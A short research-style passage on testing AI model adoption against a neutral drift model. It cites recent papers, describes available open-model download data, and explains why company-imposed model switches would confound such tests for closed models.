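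No published study seems to have compared records of model adoption with a neutral baseline. Two recent papers come close. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the theory of drift and selection to successive generations of trained models. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), people start or stop using AI by imitating each other, and neutral imitation produces no change on average. However, that paper addresses whether people use AI at all, not which model they choose.

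Such a study is already possible for open models. Hugging Face displays only total downloads, so Bhandari and colleagues had to record daily figures themselves from September 2024. *Economies of Open Intelligence* has since released weekly figures going back to 2020. The dates and declared parents of derived models are also public.

Outsiders lack the basic data needed to measure the fitness of the leading closed models. They would need to know how many people used each version every week, which version those people had used before, and whether they chose it or received it by default. When a company replaces one model with another for everyone, a single decision moves millions of users at once. A neutral-model test that counted these switches as independent choices would confidently reject drift, but the result would not show what users prefer.
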